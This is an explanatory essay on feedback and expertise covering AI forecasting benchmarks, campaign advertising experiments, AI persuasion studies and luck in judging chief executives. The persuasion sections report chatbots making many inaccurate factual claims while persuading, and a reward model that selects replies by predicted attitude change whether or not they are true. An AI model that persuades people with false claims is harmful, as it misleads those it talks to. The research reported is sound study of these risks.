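Feedback from old questions can also be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues warn mainly about leaked answers. A model's training text may include the outcome. A search limited to pages from before the chosen date can still return an article that its publisher later updated, and a search engine may rank old pages higher because their topics later turned out to matter. The system's score then overstates its forecasting ability, because the system already had some information about the answer.

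The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone wrote 100 questions in 2022 asking whether various events would happen by the end of 2030. By 2026, ten of the events have happened and the other 90 still could. Only the ten questions with the answer yes have been resolved, so a model trained on them would learn to predict yes every time, even though just one in ten of the events has happened so far.

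Many questions may also depend on the same event. If a hundred of them depend on one presidential election, a system that confidently predicts the winner will score well on all hundred because of a single good guess.

Adding more old questions of the same kind does not remove these mismatches, which also affect tests. As *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out, most claims that bots had caught up with the best human forecasters were based on old questions, and large tests on live questions had not reliably reproduced that result. Forecasting systems therefore need to be tested on questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems make their forecasts.

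### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test that uses questions whose answers are not yet known. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

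In October 2025 people were still clearly ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

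Finding no clear difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equal, and the human forecasts in this comparison are old. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and a statistical adjustment is used to compare them with systems that answer newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its own project's experiments found that forecasters do better in teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

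Both sides were given a recent market price with the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, estimates how much this price helped. It uses the Brier Index, on which constant guesses of 50 percent score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who copied the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

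Most of the typical model's apparent skill on these questions came from people betting on a market. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Half of the questions were also nearly settled, with prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast to copy, and systems had matched superforecasters on them by May 2026. But looking up large amounts of data helps on those questions, and that suits machines.

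### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a cleaner comparison of people and bots since 2024. Developers enter their bots to compete for prizes, and a team of ten "Pros", chosen for their records on the site, answers the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

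On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did, and an average of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
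|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots closed almost entirely between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would not pass the Pros until mid-2027. The spring result is based on 99 questions, and its margin of error ranges from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The Pros did better on 64 percent of those questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

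The best individual forecasters were still people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Combining the bots' forecasts helped only if the bots were good. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots rather than the best ten, their score against the Pros dropped to −12.

### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

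However, on 5 September 2026 an AI system won another of Metaculus's competitions, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

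The Cup differs from the match against the Pros. Metaculus runs it three times a year, for four months each time, and scores forecasters on their average accuracy over the life of each question. This rewards frequent updating, and a bot can check the news every hour without getting tired. Hundreds of people and bots enter, but the people are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026) encourages developers to enter their bots to compare them with people, although bots cannot win prizes.

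Entrants could probably also see the community's forecasts, since in 2025 Metaculus advised people taking part in the Cup to check them. Hindustan Times does not report whether Liang's bot checked them. If it did, part of its success would reflect skill at improving on a human crowd's forecasts, as with the market prices on ForecastBench.

Luck also plays a large part with about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted before the win. People had taken the top two places in the spring. In August, when bots already held five of the top ten places, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* described such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a startup that competes in the Cup, so he had little reason to play down the bots' results.

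Trading profits are also live evidence, and earning them requires beating the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But because of survivorship bias, one very successful account is weak evidence of how the average system would do.

Together, these tests show that by the summer of 2026 good AI systems were forecasting about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A year earlier, people had been ahead. The tests do not show that AI is clearly better, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters still stands.

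### Where the skill came from

The systems that compete in these tournaments are mostly general language models inside a program that guides their research. Much of their progress has come from improvements in the underlying models, which companies did not build mainly to predict elections. In spring 2026 the best of Metaculus's own bots, a general model with a standard prompt and a news search, finished outside the top ten, behind specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that the general models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

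This is some evidence against a strict form of verifier dependence, since most of the ability seems to have carried over from other training. It is not conclusive, because AI companies don't disclose everything they train on, and developers can tune forecasting systems on old questions, which have exact answers.

Equal scores don't show how much forecasting can still improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that forecasters are near the limit. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sport is a poor guide to the rest of the world because leagues work hard to make matches even. He sees about a 70 percent chance that AI will pull far ahead of the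 best human forecasters. The bots' score against the Pros should soon become clearly positive if Alexander is right, and settle near zero if Reeves is right.

### Why a few months say little about decades

None of these tests reaches far into the future. The Metaculus questions resolve within months. ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in spring 2026 that the resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

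Training a model on past questions removes the wait for answers, but this is difficult to do for long-range forecasts. For questions that take six months to resolve, a developer needs a model whose training text ends at least six months ago. For twenty-year questions, the text must end at least twenty years ago. The developer could build such a model, but would have much less text to use, and all the answers would come from the same stretch of history. A financial crisis or a pandemic in those years would affect hundreds of questions at once, so a thousand questions might provide only a few dozen independent lessons. The problem is worse for human forecasters, who see only two or three twenty-year periods in a lifetime.

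If chaos limits long-range forecasts, as Barak and Edelman suppose, more practice would not improve them much. Weather forecasts are no better than chance beyond about 15 days, and faster computers have not removed that limit. Nobody knows where the limit is for politics, or whether it is the same for wars as for elections. Superforecasters extended the useful range of political forecasts from 60 days to 300, so ordinary forecasters had not reached the limit.

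Strategists also need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government imposes a tariff and what will happen if it does not. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Feedback on conditional questions is also poorer because, as in bail decisions, nobody sees the result of the option not taken.

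## Campaign professionals and persuasive chatbots: feedback that is seldom collected

An election result shows a forecaster whether her prediction was right, but a campaigner needs to know how many votes her own choices won or lost, and she can't learn that from the result. It combines the effects of thousands of decisions about speeches, issues, advertisements and canvassing with those of the economy, the opponent and the news, so a winning campaign may have succeeded despite its advertising.

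More detailed records don't solve the problem. Voters who met a canvasser might support the candidate more often than voters who did not, but the two groups probably differed before the visits, because the campaign chose whom to visit and people who dislike a candidate are less likely to talk to her volunteers. The campaign would need to know how the same voters would have behaved without the visit, just as the hospitals needed to know how asthma patients would have fared without intensive care. Canvassers see how people react on the doorstep, but a voter can agree politely and then vote for someone else.

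A campaign can create a fair comparison by choosing at random whom to contact, but it needs a great many voters to detect a small effect. If about half of them already support the candidate, the number required in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 3.92 / d²

where d is the share of voters the contact wins over. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level of significance. A visit that wins over one voter in a hundred requires about 39,000 voters in each group, and one that wins over one in a thousand requires about 3.9 million. Few canvassers will ever speak to that many people, and ballots are secret, so they would not know how the people they met had voted.

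The real effects of campaign contact seem to be small. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and found that in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, contact from campaigns almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters.

### Guessing which messages persuade

If campaigners rarely learn what works, their intuitions should be poor. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested this by asking the public and practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. The practitioners did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and both groups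 did barely better than chance. An early version of the paper, quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*, proposes that poor intuitions may help explain why political persuasion often has limited effects.

These practitioners therefore had no clear advantage over people who don't work in politics. This fits the parity reply, but it does not show that missing feedback is the cause. The messages may have had few visible features that predict their effects, in which case even a practitioner with perfect records would have had little to learn.

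Professionals do better in some settings. *Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a study in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Behavioural scientists often see the results of experiments, which may have helped them, but seven messages are too few to support a general conclusion.

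### What campaigns gain from experiments

Campaigns can also test their messages instead of relying on intuition. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans on over 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched a randomly chosen video, either one of a campaign's advertisements or an unrelated public service announcement, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

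The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average, so it is common for an advertisement to be 50 percent more or less persuasive than average.

This variation makes testing valuable. If effects follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of five advertisements will on average be about 59 percent more persuasive than a typical one. No test is perfect, and if its errors are as large as the true differences between advertisements, the expected gain from picking the apparent winner drops to about 42 percent. That is still a lot for a campaign that spends most of its money on advertising.

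Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that pay $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each test subject. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, so a $1 million campaign would gain 5,000 votes without testing. Testing added 1,581 votes. For a $5 million campaign, testing added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 it would otherwise gain. Rich campaigns benefit more because they can afford better tests and show the winning advertisement to more people. The simulations suggest that a campaign should spend about 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing.

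The experiments also help explain why practitioners predict so poorly. Research assistants rated the advertisements on features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or the use of facts. No feature reliably predicted success across elections. "Pushiness" came closest, as it predicted better opinions of the candidate in both groups of 2020 races, but it did not reliably predict vote choice. Even this result is doubtful, because the raters often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. The main features together accounted for at most 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice within a single type of race, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

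A consultant who had learnt exactly what worked in 2018 could therefore have been wrong in 2020, because voters' concerns and opponents' messages change between the learning setting and the target setting. Testing helps because it measures particular advertisements shortly before they run, so nobody has to find a lasting rule. Practitioners may notice useful features that the research assistants did not rate, but the experiment with 172 messages provides little evidence that they do.

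Survey tests are a proxy for votes. The simulations scale the survey results down by a factor of about 100 to match estimates of television advertising's effect in the field. They also assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion, so the best one in a survey is also the best on television. Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of this assumption. It would fail if, for instance, some advertisements had strong effects that faded quickly while others had weaker effects that lasted longer. Four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, although the other four analysed the data independently.

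### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers can test chatbots in far larger experiments than an individual campaigner could run. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. Most comparisons measure persuasion as the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

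GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive in a discussion than in a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues then separated several influences that people often confuse.

| What changed | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when their later training was the same |
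| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | +2.3 | Much lower in the most persuasive models |
| Training on copies of successful conversations | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points more claims accurate |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion | +2.3 in open models | 2.2 points fewer claims accurate |

Giving the model details about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only about 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from using 100 times as much computing power.

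Models were more persuasive when told to provide facts than when given any of seven other instructions, including to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Two of the seven, moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The more factual claims a model made under a given instruction, the more persuasive it usually was.

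Many of those claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check 466,769 of them, and a sample of its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

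The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible may run out of true ones that come easily.

### Attitude change as a training signal

To choose replies by how well they would persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues first had to turn people's answers into a score that a machine could calculate. The method worked as follows:

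1. Participants rated an issue before and after talking to a model, which gave the researchers a measure of attitude change for each conversation.
2. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a "reward model", a version of GPT-4o that read a conversation up to some point and predicted how persuasive it would be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn.
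4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

The reward model is an automatic verifier for short-term persuasion. It let the system score and compare a dozen replies at once. Without it, testing one reply took a paid participant several minutes, and nobody could try a second reply on the same person in the same state of mind. The system used the scores only to choose among drafts, but a developer could also use them for reinforcement learning.

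The method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version). The method raised the effect of leading commercial models by only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

Training a model to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not clearly help. One possible reason is that many of them succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and successes alone don't show which replies made the difference. The reward model was trained on a larger set of conversations, which allowed more comparison between successes and failures. Similarly, a campaigner who studies only winning campaigns cannot tell which tactics made the difference.

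The signal measures what participants say immediately after a conversation, so it rewards any reply that changes their answer, whether or not the reply is true. Listeners provide little protection against false replies. In later experiments by many of the same researchers, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up.

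### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

Those later experiments, reported by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. The four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI followed the instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which were to use facts.

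The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions that all the groups argued for. The selected laypeople were among the best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Both the debaters and these laypeople earned bonuses based on how well they did relative to AI. The canvassers received £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

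| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Four days' notice and a practice tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | One week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten proposals. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 percent of those who spoke to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect matched the average for AI.

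The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who did also gave more.

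The paper is a preprint, released before peer review, but its authors registered the designs of all four experiments in advance. They have published their data and analysis code but only 24 of the transcripts, because the rest often contain personal information and could help someone train persuasive models. Earlier work partly supports the results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI was at least as persuasive as ordinary online workers, but also a 2023 review in which early systems were no more persuasive than people on average. Six of the preprint's authors also worked on the 2025 experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence that packing a conversation with facts makes it persuasive.

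The rules may also have favoured AI. Neither participants nor persuaders could paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep people from secretly using AI, but a real campaign could give its staff prepared answers. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to convince, so the study did not test the advantage that a friend, a doctor or a respected local politician may have.

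### Feedback, knowledge or speed

The second of the 2026 experiments tested where AI's lead came from. In the first, elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made one group of AI persuaders match the debaters' approximate message length and response time. This lowered AI's persuasiveness by 4.2 points, eliminating its lead over debaters who had by then received extra coaching.

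The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation rather than 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

This is strong evidence that volume mattered, but it does not isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction also shortened the messages and made participants wait longer. An experiment could separate these effects by having AI send equally long messages at the same speed, some with many factual claims and others with few.

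Writing 37 relevant claims on any of ten policies takes wide knowledge as well as speed. The debaters had spent about 16 paid hours researching those policies by the time they were coached. The restricted AI did as well as these specialists, so its knowledge took the place of their research, but it showed no greater skill at choosing the right few words.

Better feedback probably explains less of AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models without training them further to persuade. Feedback from the 2025 experiments had helped them choose the instructions, and developers' training on users' approval may also have helped the models persuade. But most of the models' ability seems to come from general training. As in forecasting, this counts against strict verifier dependence.

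Brief feedback also did little for the debaters. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's attitude and what AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on participants' attitudes rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

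Their own results may have been too noisy to learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the true effects of persuaders within the same group typically differ by only about 0.7 points. Suppose that luck and differences among listeners make the result of a single conversation vary by about 15 points. A debater's average over 20 conversations would then vary by about 3.4 points by chance, and she would need about 460 conversations to reduce that to 0.7. A reward model trained on 56,000 conversations can find patterns that a person could not detect in 20.

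The canvassers had held thousands of conversations, and fundraisers often find out at once whether someone will give. But they had presumably learnt mostly by speaking to people, and in text they could not use their tone of voice or physical presence. Their defeat shows that their experience did not transfer well enough to text, but it is only weak evidence of how they would do on a doorstep.

### From a survey answer to a vote

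In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero, leaving AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants gave away.

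Measuring attitudes immediately therefore identified the more persuasive side correctly but greatly overstated its lasting effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A developer who wants lasting persuasion could instead train a system on follow-up answers, but would have to wait months for each result and would lose participants who did not return.

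Votes are even further removed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on actions, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore used different instructions for the donation experiment, telling the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. The experiment also provides little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, since people may be glad to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity.

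The effect on an election would depend on timing and reach, as a rough calculation shows. If 5 percent of voters had one such conversation on the eve of an election, a 12.9-point effect would add about 0.65 points to the candidate's share of the vote. This generously assumes that each point of attitude change is worth a percentage point of support among those voters. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, only 1.9 points of the effect would remain, adding about 0.1 points to the candidate's share. Either gain could decide a very close race, but getting 5 percent of voters to take part unpaid might be the hardest part, since participants in the experiments were paid to discuss policy for a median of 14 minutes.

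In a contested election, opponents would also respond, so voters would hear several sides, whereas participants in these experiments heard only one. If two campaigns used equally persuasive AI and reached the same people, much of the effect might cancel out. If one used AI and the other used people, and their effects simply subtracted, the AI campaign's immediate lead of 5.6 points in the follow-up group would shrink to 1.5 after about ten months. The effects may not subtract this simply, because a voter who has heard the other side may examine each new claim more critically. AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

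A campaign could measure this by randomly assigning voters an AI persuader, a human persuader or no persuader from its own side, and separately assigning them an opposing persuader. After the election, it would have to ask them how they voted. The AI persuaders could hold all their conversations in a few days, but the campaign would still need tens of thousands of voters to detect a difference of one percentage point, and the result might not hold for the next election.

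## Founders, executives and AI managers: few trials and late results

A chief executive can rarely test a merger before committing to it, whereas a campaign can test an advertisement on thousands of people before running it. She makes only a few major decisions in a career, and each may take years to succeed or fail. During those years rivals respond and the economy changes, so even when the result is clear, she can't tell how much her decision contributed. She also never sees how her company would have done if she had bought a different firm or none.

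She can study other companies, but the failures are hard to find. A Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) article on the management scholar Jerker Denrell explains that companies with unsuccessful strategies go out of business or change course, and that firms promote managers with good results and remove those with bad ones. An ambitious manager who imitates the people at the top may therefore copy risks that ruined others, as in Hogarth's case C.

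*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of models in which luck produces patterns that look like skill, shows why risky practices look better than they are when only surviving firms are studied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious practice and a risky one both return 5 percent on average, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 percentage points, and that every firm that loses money closes. The surviving cautious firms will have earned 6.4 percent on average and the surviving risky ones 14 percent. Someone who studies only the survivors will recommend the risky practice, although 37 percent of the firms that tried it closed, compared with 16 percent of those that tried the cautious one.

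The review describes a similar gap in what founders learn. Suppose people considering starting a business overestimate demand as often as they underestimate it. Those who guess too high enter the market and are disappointed, while many who guess too low stay out and never discover their mistake. Founders as a group then look overconfident, even though the original forecasts were right on average.

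### Lasting success among identical firms

Ten good years may not be much better evidence of skill than one, because the effects of luck can last. In *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, Denrell (2004) showed that long-lasting differences in profit can arise among firms that start out identical. In one of his models, chance moves each firm's costs up or down and the changes accumulate. A lucky firm ends up with lower costs than its rivals and keeps earning more until enough bad luck removes the advantage.

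If two such firms start level, the chance that one of them leads in every one of the next ten years is about 35 percent, while the chance that each leads for exactly five years is only about 6 percent. These odds are more lopsided than most people expect, because luck evens out only when each year starts afresh, and here each year starts from where the last one ended.

Denrell's lucky firm has lower costs, so an investor would be right to prefer it. But it would be a mistake to credit its managers with the advantage and copy their decisions.

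Luck can also make a few firms enormous. *Chance Explanations* uses the example of a firm that is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50 percent each year. One good year and one bad year leave it 25 percent smaller, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If 1,024 such firms start at the same size, the typical one shrinks to about 24 percent of that size after ten years. On average, one firm has ten good years in a row and grows to 58 times its original size. A business school could write a case study about that firm, even though the firm's methods were no better than the others'.

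Real companies' growth looks close to random, in that the factors researchers have measured explain little of it. The review concludes that people can learn little about the causes of growth by studying companies that grew fast. But some of the unexplained variation may come from skills that nobody has measured. If a model that leaves out skill reproduces a pattern, then skill isn't needed to produce that pattern, but managers may still have it. The simplest model also predicts too few cases of extreme growth and decline, and it doesn't predict that large firms' growth varies less than small firms' does. Later models fit these facts better by assuming, for example, that firms that have captured many opportunities are more likely to capture the next.

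Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, used the same idea to set a standard for judging whether a firm's success is more than luck. They modelled the rankings of American companies from 1965 to 2008 as a process in which next year's position depends only on this year's, with the same odds for every firm. A streak of high rankings counts as evidence of more than luck only if it lasts longer than this process would produce. The number of companies also matters, because a streak that one firm in a thousand would achieve by luck should appear about five times among 5,000 firms, and those five are the ones most likely to attract attention.

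The most successful firms may be worse examples to copy than moderately successful ones. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, question the usual assumption that better performance indicates greater ability. In their model, as *A normative theory of luck* summarises it, exceptional success tends to occur where early gains strongly reinforce themselves, and early luck can outweigh merit in those settings.

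A simpler example, again with invented figures, has a similar result. Each firm's performance is its manager's skill plus noise, and skill has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the firms are in stable markets, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are in volatile markets, where it has a standard deviation of 3. Among firms that perform 2 points above average, managers' skill is on average 0.78 above the mean. Among firms 5 points above average, it is only 0.50 above the mean, because nearly all of these firms are in volatile markets.

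Selection over time doesn't necessarily solve this. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive a selection process can rise and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. A company that keeps promoting its best performers may therefore not end up with its most skilled managers at the top.

### How much chief executives matter

Researchers have tried to measure the CEO effect, the share of the variation in companies' performance that is associated with who is in charge. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns. They remove the variation associated with the year, the industry and the company, then calculate how much of the rest coincides with changes of chief executive. Estimates have most often been near 15 percent of the total variation.

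Fitza (2014), in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, argued that this method counts luck as part of chief executives' effect on company returns. His sample came from the 1,500 largest American firms between 1993 and 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). When he replaced the companies' returns with random numbers and repeated the analysis, the method still attributed 13.3 percent of the variation to chief executives. This happened because most executives serve for only a few years, and the average of four random numbers will almost always differ from the average of the next four. With the real returns, the figure was 17.7 percent. Fitza subtracted 13.8 percent, the upper end of the range from his random trials, which left 3.9 percent that he could distinguish from chance.

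Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, repeated his analysis on a similar sample and then tried two alternatives. The first was a measure adjusted for the fit a model gains simply by having more variables. The second was multilevel modelling, which estimates how widely executives differ while allowing for chance variation in averages based on few observations.

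| Analysis | CEO effect in real returns | CEO effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, Fitza's method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted measure | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

A good method should find no effect in random numbers, and both alternatives pass that test. They answer Fitza's objection for luck that changes every year, the kind his random numbers contained. But some luck lasts for most of an executive's tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the examples of a new chief executive who benefits from a product her predecessor developed, and of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Their method would attribute the results to the current chief executive in both cases, and they acknowledge that they have not dealt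 with this.

They suggest that such luck should cancel out over many executives, because it hides distinctive performance as often as it creates it. Luck can cancel out of an average, but the CEO effect is a measure of spread, and luck usually increases spread. Suppose executives' skill changes returns with a standard deviation of 3 points, and lasting luck does the same independently. Their variances add to 9 + 9 = 18, and the analysis attributes all of it to the executives, even though half comes from luck. Luck would cancel out only if skilled executives tended to be unlucky.

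Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever method researchers use. Quigley and colleagues (2021) still wrote that evidence for a meaningfully large effect was growing. The dispute is hard to settle with company records alone because they do not show how a company would have done under a different chief executive in the same years.

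Even if the larger estimate is right, an executive has little to learn from. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, lasting differences between executives have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, compared with about 5.7 points for unexplained year-to-year variation. If a board knew exactly what to expect from the firm and its industry, lasting differences between executives would account for about 68 percent of the variation in five-year averages. That might be enough to judge an executive's tenure as a whole, even with some luck mixed in, but she couldn't use it to work out which of her decisions had worked. Quigley and Graffin also find that the effect of executives declines substantially when they measure performance two or three years later, when some longer-term decisions should be showing results.

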